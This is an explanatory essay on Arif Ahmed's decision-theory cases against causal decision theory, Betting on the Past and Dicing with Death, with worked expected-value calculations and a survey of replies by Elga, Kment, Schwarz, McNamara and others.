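# Arif Ahmed's Cases Against Causal Decision Theory: Betting on the Past and Dicing with Death

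## How causal and evidential decision theory evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The usual method is to list the ways things might turn out, work out how good and how likely each one is, and take the option that does best on average. Philosophers disagree about how to assess the likelihoods, because a choice can be evidence of something that it does not cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent takes this evidence into account and picks the act whose performance would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she picks the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed her opinions about whatever the act cannot influence.

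Arif Ahmed defends EDT, partly by devising problems in which following CDT looks like a terrible idea. Two of them are Betting on the Past, where an agent bets on what the past determined her to do, and Dicing with Death, where an agent can pay for a coin toss whose outcome a predictor cannot foresee.

### Credence, utility and expected value

An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The utility of an outcome measures how much she wants it. In problems about money, writers usually count one dollar as one unit of utility. To get the expected value of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that she will get it, then adds up the products. A free ticket with a 30% chance of paying $10 has an expected value of $3.

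The chance of an outcome often depends on the act, and ignoring this leads to mistakes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she has fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She concludes that she shouldn't study, because not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Weighted by these probabilities, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

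Causal and evidential decision theorists both accept that correction, but they disagree about what "the probability of passing if she studies" means, because there are two ways to suppose that something is true.

### The two formulas

Suppose that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who adds this to her existing beliefs, as if a historian had just discovered it, will conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, because she knows he didn't. Someone who instead asks what would have happened if the weapons programme had succeeded will probably answer that Hitler would have used them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also uses this example and calls the first kind of supposition indicative and the second subjunctive.

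EDT works with indicative supposition. Its formula is

V(A) = Σₛ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, and u(A & S) is the utility of doing A in state S. Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given A, defined as Cr(S & A) divided by Cr(A). The agent therefore weights each outcome by how probable she would consider the state if she learned that she does A.

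CDT works with subjunctive supposition:

U(A) = Σₛ Cr(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

The counterfactual conditional A □→ S means "if A were done, S would hold". The agent now weights each outcome by her credence that the state would hold if she did A. If she is sure that her act makes no difference to S, this weight is her credence in S, whichever act she considers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested the formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated and published it in 1978. The letters V, for news value, and U, for efficacy in reaching one's goals, come from Gibbard and Harper.

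This version of CDT assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to. That is doubtful for a coin toss, so there are other versions. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is neither true that she would lose $99 nor true that she would lose $100, both outcomes get a weight of zero, so the bet has a value of zero and the formula permits her to buy it. Lewis avoided this by having the agent weigh hypotheses about what the chances would be if she acted in each way. Gallow shows that, given some mild assumptions, the main versions agree when there is a fact about what each act would lead to, as there is in Newcomb's problem.

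### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle for which the two formulas give different answers, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor (anyone or anything whose earlier forecast of her choice affects her payoff) has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take it alone, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all this, and she is 99% confident that the forecast matches her choice, whichever she makes.

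| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The million dollars is already in the opaque box or already absent, and the agent's choice does not affect which. CDT therefore uses the same credence, x, that the money is there when evaluating both options. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000x. Taking both is worth $1,001,000x + $1,000(1 − x), or $1,000,000x + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever x is.

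People who take one box point out that nearly everyone who does so gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. Causalists, who defend CDT, reply that the one-boxers were lucky in what they were offered. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them with business-class passengers, who are richer on average than people in economy, though nobody gets rich by upgrading. The same chapter gives an argument that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will want her to take both. The agent knows this without hearing the friend's advice, and it seems perverse to go against it.

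EDT also has the odd consequence, noticed by Brian Skyrms, that the agent should pay a large sum to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. Suppose the predictor threatens to show her the contents unless she pays $100,000. Once she has seen them, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. On the numbers above, an agent who is going to take both can expect $11,000, whereas one who pays and then takes only the opaque box can expect $890,000.

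EDT looks even stranger in a medical version of the problem. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but does no harm, and EDT seems to require giving it up. Evidentialists answer with the tickle defence. The agent can feel her desire to smoke, and feeling it already gives her all the evidence about the gene that smoking would. Given the desire, smoking is no longer evidence of cancer, and the two theories agree. This is a decent answer for agents who know their own desires and act on them, but it leaves open what to say about other agents.

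### Dominance

The causalist can argue for taking both boxes without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, and taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 in each column of the table. But the student who didn't want to study reasoned in the same way, so dominance needs some restriction on the states. Causalists apply it only to states that the acts cannot influence. This rules out the student's argument, because studying influences whether the student passes, but allows the argument for taking both boxes, because taking a box does not influence yesterday's forecast.

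Ahmed restricts the principle differently. Weirich (2015) explains in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that Ahmed applies it only when the acts are no evidence about the states, and in Newcomb's problem they are excellent evidence. Both restrictions block the student's mistake, but under the causalist's version the agent should take both boxes. Ahmed's version doesn't apply when the states are the predictor's forecasts, so the choice depends on expected value, which under EDT favours taking one box. Weirich rightly concludes that an appeal to dominance can't decide the matter.

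Relabelling the table's columns "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" does not defeat the causalist's argument. With these labels, taking one box pays $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. But the new columns fail the causalist's condition because whether the forecast is right depends on what the agent does. A forecast of one box, for example, comes true only if she takes one box. The CDT formula still gives the same result with these columns. Her credence that the forecast would be right if she took one box is just x, her credence that the forecast was "one box", so taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more.

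Dominance matters to Ahmed because it lets him attack every version of CDT at once. In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed (2010) argues that any theory worth calling causal will prefer a dominating act whenever the agent knows that the acts don't influence the states. If that preference is absurd in some case, every version of CDT gets that case wrong, whatever formula it uses.

### Determinism and small miracles

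CDT evaluates each of an agent's options, including those she will not in fact take, by what would happen if she took it. This is awkward if determinism is true, meaning that the past state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. If the past and the laws fix that an agent takes both boxes, then any possible world in which she takes only one has either a different past or a breach of our laws, because the same past under the same laws would have led her to take both.

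As Gallow (2022) points out in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, under determinism the standard theories of counterfactuals imply that one of two natural claims about what would have happened if an agent had chosen otherwise is false: that no law of nature would have failed, or that the early history of the universe would have been the same. Gallow adds that rejecting either claim causes trouble for theories that rely on counterfactuals, including causal decision theory.

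The standard choice is to hold the past fixed rather than the laws. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, starts from how people ordinarily talk. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But one can also argue that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this reasoning back-tracking, because it revises the past to fit a change in the present. He allows that it can be acceptable in special contexts, but people soon return to the ordinary way of speaking, which holds the quarrel fixed. A non-backtracking counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if one acted differently, with the past held as it was until shortly before the act.

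To show how this could work in a deterministic world, Lewis imagines that Richard Nixon presses the nuclear button, which in fact he never does. In one possible world, history matches ours exactly until shortly before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to the actual laws, and he presses the button. The laws hold from then on, and the missiles fly. In another world, no law is ever broken, and Nixon presses the button because the past was different. On Lewis's definition of determinism, two worlds that both always obey the actual laws are either alike at all times or never exactly alike through any stretch of time, so this second world differs from ours even in the remotest past.

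A counterfactual is true, roughly, if its second half holds in the closest worlds where its first half does. Lewis counts the world with the stray neurons as closer to ours because a long stretch of perfectly matching history outweighs one "tiny miracle". Putting history back on its actual course after the press would take a large miracle, with an enormous number of separate breaches of natural law to wipe out every trace, down to the fingerprint and the light waves leaving the window. Lewis's ranking puts avoiding such large miracles first, perfect match of particular facts second, and avoiding small breaches third.

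The word "miracle" is a little misleading, because nothing breaks the laws of the world it happens in. The neurons break our laws, in a world whose own laws, if it has any, are slightly different. The phrase "shortly before" allows for the time that changes take. For example, a match that lies a foot away from the striking surface has to travel there before anyone can strike it. Philosophers have criticised Lewis's ranking a good deal, but *Causal Decision Theory is false* relies only on the much more widely accepted result that the past stays as it was until just before the act.

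Causalists can hardly give that result up. If the agent in Newcomb's problem may reason that, were she to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, then the CDT formula also favours one box, and nothing distinctively causal is left. But if causalists keep the result, then an agent who is certain of determinism and certain that the laws hold must, oddly, evaluate the acts she won't perform by considering worlds where the laws fail, even though she is certain she doesn't live in one. This is harmless for most decisions, since a few neurons firing differently would change nothing she cares about, but not when she is offered a bet on the past or on the laws.

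### Cases for people who take both boxes

Ahmed's 2010 draft already contained such a bet on the past. He published the argument as "Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past" in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, online in September 2013 and in print in 2014. "Causal Decision Theory" (2013), in the *Philosophical Review*, presented a companion case about betting on the laws, and "Dicing with Death" followed in *Analysis* in 2014. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (Ahmed 2014) includes the bets on the past and on the laws in a chapter on deterministic cases.

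Many causalists are happy to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even when the predictor is certain to be right, so they don't see CDT's recommendation to do so as an objection to the theory. Ahmed wanted a case where they would balk at what CDT recommends. He reports in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that he tried his bet on people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, and that everyone, causalists included, chose as EDT recommends. This was not a controlled survey, and the causalists insisted that CDT, properly understood, favours the same bet.

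Ahmed's second complaint about Newcomb's problem is that only a "space cadet" (a term he borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey) could believe in an infallible predictor. A causalist can dismiss the fact that causal decision theory gives such people bad advice. But many sensible people believe both that they choose freely and that the past determines what they choose, and a theory of rational choice ought to work for them. The bets on the past and on the laws avoid Ahmed's complaint because neither needs a predictor, though Dicing with Death again involves an uncanny one.

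## Betting on the Past: a bet on what the past determined you to do

Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, P, written on it. Suzie has to take one of two bets he offers on P. With Bet 1 she risks $1 to win $10, and with Bet 2 she risks $10 to win $1. Before she chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she takes Bet 2.

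| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism but also thinks she is free to take either bet. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed has her raise her hand to take Bet 1 and lower it to take Bet 2. The "distant past" is Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Any date would do, as long as it comes well before the small miracle that, according to Lewis, would have occurred just before her choice if she had chosen differently.

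### A bet that is sure to lose

Let p be Suzie's credence in P. Nothing she does now affects what happened in 10 million BC, so under CDT she uses p to evaluate both bets. Kment calculates in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9, whatever p is.

But Suzie also knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past and the laws did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1. A bookie who offered the two bets repeatedly could collect $1 each time from anyone who followed CDT.

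Ahmed also describes Bet 1 as a bet against the laws of nature, because it pays $10 only in worlds where a small miracle makes Suzie take it. The columns of the table could equally be "the laws hold for the next five minutes" and "the laws fail". Taking Bet 1 then means staking $1, at ten to one, on the laws failing, which Suzie is certain won't happen.

An obvious response is to cross out the two cells that can't come about, which leaves a loss of $1 against a gain of $1. Ahmed replies that a causalist isn't entitled to do this. Before she decides, Suzie has some credence in P, and CDT requires her to keep that credence when she supposes that she takes Bet 1, which gives weight to the $10 prize. Some of the replies below amend CDT so that she can cross the cells out.

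### Newcomb's problem again, and an 80% version

A causalist might say that this is only Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, with P as the forecast that Suzie will take Bet 2, and that everyone already knew CDT favours the less lucrative act in such cases. Ahmed answers that even the causalists in his informal poll preferred Bet 2.

Another response is that determinism is false, or that nobody chooses freely if it is true. Ahmed replies with a version in which the past is only an 80% reliable sign of the act. Let Q be a past state that is true in 80% of cases where she takes Bet 2 and false in 80% of cases where she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it isn't, and Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it isn't. If q is her credence in Q, CDT values Bet 1 at 4q − 1 dollars and Bet 2 at 4q − 3, so Bet 1 is better by $2. Evidential decision theory treats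 the act as evidence about Q, so it values Bet 1 at 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20 and Bet 2 at $0.20. The two theories would still disagree if any amount between $1 and $4 replaced both $3 amounts.

This shows that the conflict doesn't depend on determinism. But the case is much less embarrassing for the causalist, because Bet 1 no longer always loses. One in five people who take it wins $3, and someone who would take both boxes from an 80% accurate predictor can defend Bet 1 on the same grounds. Ahmed's better point is that it would be strange if evidence from physics could show that CDT gave no guidance on the decisions people actually face.

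### Schwarz on the wording and the payment

Wolfgang Schwarz suspects that people prefer Bet 2 because of how Ahmed presents the case. Schwarz's *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on a chapter of Ahmed's book, starts with the simplest wording of P, that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2. If P is true, she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. P is then under her control, and CDT also favours Bet 2.

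Ahmed's more careful wording mentions the laws of the actual world, where "actual" still refers to our world even when Suzie considers what would have happened in another. Schwarz thinks this brings the ambiguity back, and compares it with a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. You seem certain to win this bet, since the proposition can hardly be false. But suppose you take it and then ask what would have happened if you had bet against the proposition. Your bet would have been different from what it actually is, so the proposition would have been false and you would have won. CDT therefore seems to advise against betting on a logical truth.

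The sentence can express either a trivially true proposition or one that picks out a single, completely specific way for the world to be. Similarly, Suzie's bet on P sounds safe when "the actual laws" means whatever the laws turn out to be, and on that reading she controls P. To avoid the ambiguity, Billy should name a particular system of laws or list the past states that make P true.

It is also unclear how Billy finds out who has won. He can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so presumably he watches Suzie's hand. But then the money depends on her hand, which she controls, so she should lower it. Ahmed acknowledges the problem and suggests a version without a bookie, in which the agent simply cares about the past. She strongly wants the world to have been in a state that, under a named system of laws, leads to her lowering her hand, but she also enjoys raising it. Schwarz has no strong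 intuitions about this version but leans towards raising the hand, because the past state, like a forecast in Newcomb's problem, would be good news but is not something she can affect.

This makes Ahmed's poll much weaker evidence, since the people he asked saw a table of dollar payoffs, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, words the proposition so that it is only about the past and still finds Bet 1 absurd. Kment compares Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet. But both keep the dollar payoffs, so the worry about payment applies to their versions too.

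### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz finds Ahmed's companion case much more troubling. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory D, such as a version of Newtonian mechanics. She can raise her hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and she only wants to affirm a truth or deny a falsehood. Since she believes D, surely she should affirm it.

If counterfactuals involve Lewis's small miracles, CDT never favours affirming D. Suppose that D is true and she affirms it. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same until just before her choice, and then something would have happened that violates D, so D would have been false and her denial correct. So whenever affirming would be correct, denying would be correct too. If she gives any credence to D being false whatever she does, denying is strictly better, even if she is 99% sure that D is true.

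Ahmed had attacked the existing versions of CDT more or less one at a time, which Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, compares to whack-a-mole. Elga proves that no theory can both affirm D and always follow dominance about the past if it values an act by supposing it done and then averaging over the possible outcomes. This covers EDT and the main versions of CDT, which differ in how they suppose the act done, and any new version of CDT that values acts in the same way.

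The proof combines Betting on the Laws with a tidied-up bet on the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand. In the bet on the past, she greatly wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which is worth T. She doesn't care about affirming truths. Keeping her hand down gains her T whether or not H is true, so dominance favours it.

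P_affirm(X) is the probability of X supposing she raises her hand, and P_deny(X) is its probability supposing she keeps it down. The argument goes as follows.

1. If the theory follows dominance, M × P_affirm(H) must be less than M × P_deny(H) + T. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so P_affirm(H) ≤ P_deny(H).
2. If D is true and she raises her hand, then the world in 1900 was in a state that, under D, leads to her raising it. That is what H says, so P_affirm(D) ≤ P_affirm(H).
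3. If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false, because H and D together entail that she raises it. So P_deny(H) ≤ P_deny(not-D).

Putting these together gives

P_affirm(D) ≤ P_affirm(H) ≤ P_deny(H) ≤ P_deny(not-D).

But a theory favours affirming D in Betting on the Laws only if P_affirm(D) is greater than P_deny(not-D). Suppose, for example, that D is 90% likely on the supposition that she affirms it. Then H is at least 90% likely on that supposition, and dominance requires H to be at least as likely on the supposition that she denies D. Since H and a denial together rule out D, the denial is at least 90% likely to be correct.

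A causalist therefore has to either deny that she should affirm D, allow exceptions to dominance, or stop using the same method of supposition for every problem. Elga, who is a causalist, finds all three options unattractive and doesn't choose between them.

### Letting the past vary

Cian Dorr would give up the fixed past. As McNamara summarises Dorr's account, the closest worlds where someone acts differently obey our laws throughout and match our large-scale history, but differ in their microscopic history. Dorr supports this with the example of Frank, a philosopher who has devoted his career to defending a true deterministic law. On the small-miracles view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career would have been a mistake, which is very hard to believe.

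If Dorr is right, P would have been false if Suzie had taken Bet 1 and true if she had taken Bet 2. CDT then favours taking Bet 2 and affirming D. The contents of Newcomb's boxes are large-scale facts, which would be the same whatever the agent chose, so the agent can still take both boxes.

Schwarz objects that this abandons much of what made CDT attractive. If Suzie lowered her hand, the desirable past would obtain, but not because she lowered it, so it is hard to see why that past counts in favour of the act. Kment also shows that the original problem returns with a slightly different bet. Let P be the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, combined with the state that our world was actually in yesterday, determine that she takes Bet 2. On Dorr's account, the laws don't vary with her act, and "the state that our world was actually in" always refers to the same state. So her credence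 in P is again the same for both bets, and CDT again favours, by $9, the bet she is certain to lose.

### Leaving out what the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, tell the agent to ignore some counterfactuals, without revising the counterfactuals themselves. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she is 99% sure is true. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that the past state it describes, together with the laws, determines that she won't bet. She could therefore bet and win the car only in a world with different laws, and it is wishful to bet in the hope of that.

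In their theory, the agent first rules out every combination of act and state that she is certain the laws exclude. For each act, she then rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates causal expected value as usual. Betting is worth −$10 to Simone, so she refuses. With Ahmed's payoffs, Suzie takes Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the predictor is fallible, the agent has nothing to rule out and takes both boxes.

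The difficulty comes when the agent is only 99% sure that the laws exclude a combination. If she may cross out only what she is certain is excluded, a 1% doubt is enough that the theory again favors Bet 1 for Suzie. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold. Sandgren and Williamson stay neutral on this. Their theory also needs a supplement to handle Betting on the Laws, since, as Elga notes, they didn't design it to handle that case by itself.

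On Kment's theory, the agent evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. The result agrees with EDT if she is certain that those facts determine her act, agrees with CDT if she is certain that they don't, and is otherwise a weighted average of the two. The theory therefore recommends Bet 2 without a sudden jump when she becomes certain of determinism. But it also implies that anyone certain of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Most causalists will think this concedes far too much.

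Kment's treatment of Betting on the Laws also has a surprising result. Suppose there is a 60% chance that D is true and the past determines that the agent denies it, a 10% chance that D is true and the past determines that she affirms it, and a 30% chance that D is false and the laws leave her choice open. She is therefore 70% confident in D. To evaluate affirming D, she sets aside the 60% possibility, which leaves D with a probability of 10/40, or 1/4. To evaluate denying D, she sets aside the 10% possibility, which leaves not-D with a probability of 30/90, or 1/3. So she should deny a theory that she thinks is probably true. Kment accepts this result and argues that it is plausible on reflection.

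### Is it a decision at all?

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce argues that dominance doesn't apply to Betting on the Past because the agent isn't facing a genuine decision. Sandgren and Williamson quote his reason: "whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise". If each state in the table allows only one act, an agent who thinks about which state is real is trying to find out what she will do rather than choosing what to do. This argument needn't rule out every choice in a deterministic world. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which both allow either act. Suzie can't simplify her table in this way because her payoffs depend on what the past determines.

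But it is odd that caring about the past should stop her from making a decision, since she still doesn't know which bet she will take and still has to raise or lower her hand. Sandgren and Williamson add a case with three acts, A, B and C, and three possible pasts, each of which rules out one act. A pays $100 if the past rules A out, and nothing otherwise. B and C each pay $10 given any past that allows them. Two acts remain open whatever the past was, so this looks like a real choice, and A is plainly a bad one. Yet CDT favours A if the agent is confident enough that the past rules it out. A causalist needs more than Joyce's reply to explain why she shouldn't choose A.

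Schwarz is tempted by the related view that there is no fact about what to do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the relevant suppositions are undefined. This seems easier to accept for the bet on the past than for the bet on the laws, where Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition that the agent should affirm the theory she believes.

### Different suppositions for different bets

McNamara thinks that context determines which counterfactuals are relevant. We can correctly say that if Caesar had fought in Korea he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing modern or ancient weapons. Likewise, the agent in Betting on the Laws is concerned with whether D is true, so she should hold D's truth value fixed, and CDT then favours affirming D. In Newcomb's problem, she holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and takes both boxes.

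Betting on the Past raises two questions, what the past was like and whether the laws hold. Suzie can tabulate her payoffs by either one, and Ahmed used the second. She can't hold both answers fixed, because together they would rule out one of the bets. McNamara has her hold neither fixed. The theory then agrees with EDT, and she takes Bet 2.

Elga had warned that any theory of this kind must explain how the decision problem selects the right supposition. McNamara does give conditions. A question's answers must be causally independent of the act and compatible with every option, and each answer must settle what each option would pay. This excludes the question of whether Newcomb's predictor is right, because the answer depends on what the agent does. But suppose the agent knows that the predictor works out the forecast from D. The question of whether D is true then seems to meet the conditions,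 so the theory would apparently tell her to take one box.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco tries to keep dominance and still affirm D by treating the laws as a predictor of the agent's choice. On her account, the agent's credences change as she makes up her mind. Suppose the agent lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a reliable predictor has left her $10 there if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it predicted she would go. If she is 75% confident that it predicted she would stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But as she rides the bus to Secaucus, she becomes more confident that it predicted the trip, and going becomes worth more than staying.

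Elga's proof uses the same credences for both problems. Fusco replies that an agent who starts with the same credences in both may have different ones by the time she acts. In Betting on the Laws, she can move towards affirming D and become confident that D predicted this. In the bet on the past, she moves towards keeping her hand down and becomes confident that D predicted that. When the agent faces both problems at once, Fusco adds their payoffs and treats the result as a new problem, in which keeping her hand down need not dominate.

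This is probably not enough. Elga's chain of inequalities holds for any one set of credences, including those the agent ends up with in Betting on the Laws. If she still holds the state of the world in 1900 fixed when she considers denying D, denying D is at least as good as affirming it, however far her credences have moved. To avoid this, she would have to let H vary in one problem and hold it fixed in the other, which is close to what McNamara proposes. Changing credences don't help Suzie either. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of p, so she still takes Bet 1 and loses her dollar.

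## Dicing with Death: paying for a coin that a predictor cannot foresee

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a puzzle in 1978 in which, unlike in Suzie's case, CDT's advice depends on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs depend on which option she is leaning toward. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, but Death finds him there, because their appointment was always in Aleppo.

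Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes Gibbard and Harper's version of this story as a decision problem. Death's appointment book names a city, and the man dies only if he is in that city. The man knows that Death filled in the book weeks ago using highly reliable predictions. Whether he goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, his choice is strong evidence that Death will be in the same city.

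In Dicing with Death, Ahmed adds a third option. For a small fee, d, the agent can let a fair coin decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will pay, but not how the coin will land. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin (average) | 5 − d | 5 − d |

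Let q be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. Nothing she does now can move him, so CDT uses q to evaluate all three options. Going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − q), staying in Damascus is worth 10q, and the coin is worth 5 − d. The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is higher than the value of the coin. This holds for every q, however small the fee, so an agent who follows CDT never pays for the coin.

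Under EDT, her choice of city is evidence about where Death is. If he always predicts a choice of city correctly, each city is worth 0 and the coin is worth 5 − d, so EDT recommends paying any fee below 5. If he is right only 90% of the time, each city is worth 1, and EDT still recommends paying any fee below 4.

### Why a coin toss is never worth a fee

CDT's refusal to pay for the coin follows from a general feature of expected utility. Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that, under standard theory, an agent may toss a coin between two options only when she is indifferent between them. The value of the toss is an average of the values of the options, so it can't be higher than the value of the better one. Paying for the toss would also leave her knowing less about her own action than she otherwise could.

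This reasoning doesn't carry over to EDT, for which the coin breaks the link between where she goes and where Death is waiting.

James Joyce defends refusing to pay for the coin. Ahmed reports Joyce's argument in a later paper, *Frustration and Delay*, where the prize is money rather than survival. Applied to Death, the argument is that if the agent is 50% confident that Death is in Aleppo, she is 50% confident that going there is certain to save her and 50% confident that it is certain to kill her. If she uses the coin, she is certain that her chance of survival is 50%. By her own estimate the two options are equally good, so paying for the coin would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

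That is right if she may use the 50% estimate for a city she chooses herself. But she also knows that people who choose for themselves nearly always die, which is why the refusal looks so foolish.

### Changing one's mind on the way to Aleppo

Suppose the agent is 70% confident that she will go to Aleppo, gives no thought to the coin, and trusts Death's foresight completely. Then q is 0.7, Aleppo is worth 3 and Damascus is worth 7, so CDT seems to tell her to stay in Damascus. But noticing this makes her more inclined to stay. That is evidence that Death expects her in Damascus, so q falls and staying looks less good.

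Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a series of such adjustments. At each step, the agent becomes more confident that she will do whatever looks better than what she currently expects to get. She may eventually reach a deliberational equilibrium, where thinking further about what she will do no longer changes her inclinations. Here this happens when q is 0.5, so that both cities are worth 5 and the coin is worth 5 − d. She is then evenly split between the cities and certain that she won't toss. In other versions, the split can be uneven. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), life is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1, and the agent ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay.

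Causalists disagree about what she should do with this result. Joyce thinks she must first take in all the free information that her deliberation provides, and may then pick either city. Frank Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent would be in equilibrium from the start. Armendt requires neither. On his view, CDT applies to whatever credences she has when she stops thinking, so if she has to act while q is 0.7, she should stay in Damascus. If she reaches equilibrium, or can see where her deliberation is heading, she should "just pick".

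They also disagree about whether she can choose an even split. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Skyrms's agent is merely undecided, whereas Joyce's can choose to randomise if she has a suitable chance device.

She doesn't pay for the coin on any of these views. Before equilibrium, one of the cities looks better than the coin, and at equilibrium both do. The appeal to deliberation therefore corrects the impression that CDT sends her to a particular city, but it doesn't undermine Ahmed's derivation. It does show that the story also has to assume that, if she is undecided, Death can foresee how she will break the tie. Otherwise her own choice would be as unpredictable to Death as the coin, and she would have no reason to pay for it.

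### What Death can foresee

Wolfgang Schwarz works through the possibilities in a 2017 blog post, *Dicing with death*, varying whether Death can foresee the coin and whether he can foresee how the agent's indecision resolves. The table gives the average payoffs.

| Death foresees | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither | stay undecided: 5 | toss the coin: 5 − d |
| only the coin | stay undecided: 5 | go to either city: 0 |
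| only how indecision resolves | apparently, stay undecided: 0 | toss the coin: 5 − d |
| both | apparently, stay undecided: 0 | go to either city: 0 |

Schwarz concludes that CDT does better in two of the four versions and EDT in only one, the version Ahmed uses. This is a little unfair to EDT. If the agent can deliberately remain undecided, indecision is another option, and EDT also values it at 5 when Death can't foresee how it will resolve. The comparison counts against EDT only if evidentialists have to make up their minds and causalists don't.

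On closer inspection, Schwarz finds that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in Ahmed's version either. In Skyrms's model, the agent compares each option with the value of her present state of indecision. That value is usually the average value of the options she is torn between, but it would be lower if, for example, indecision caused severe pain. Here, indecision is worth 0 because Death foresees how it will resolve, so she is certain to die. An evenly split agent values each city at 5 and the coin at 5 − d. She therefore prefers every option to indecision and can't stay undecided.

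She can't settle on any other option. If she is sure she will go to Aleppo, she expects Death to be there, so going to Damascus is worth 10. If she is sure she will toss the coin, she has no idea where Death is, so going straight to either city is worth 5 and saves the coin's fee. There is therefore no equilibrium, and Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no verdict here.

To make this easier to accept, Schwarz raises the fee so that the agent loses her arms if she tosses the coin. If she is fairly sure she will toss it, going straight to Aleppo seems to give her the same chance of survival and let her keep her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational, and going straight to either city clearly isn't.

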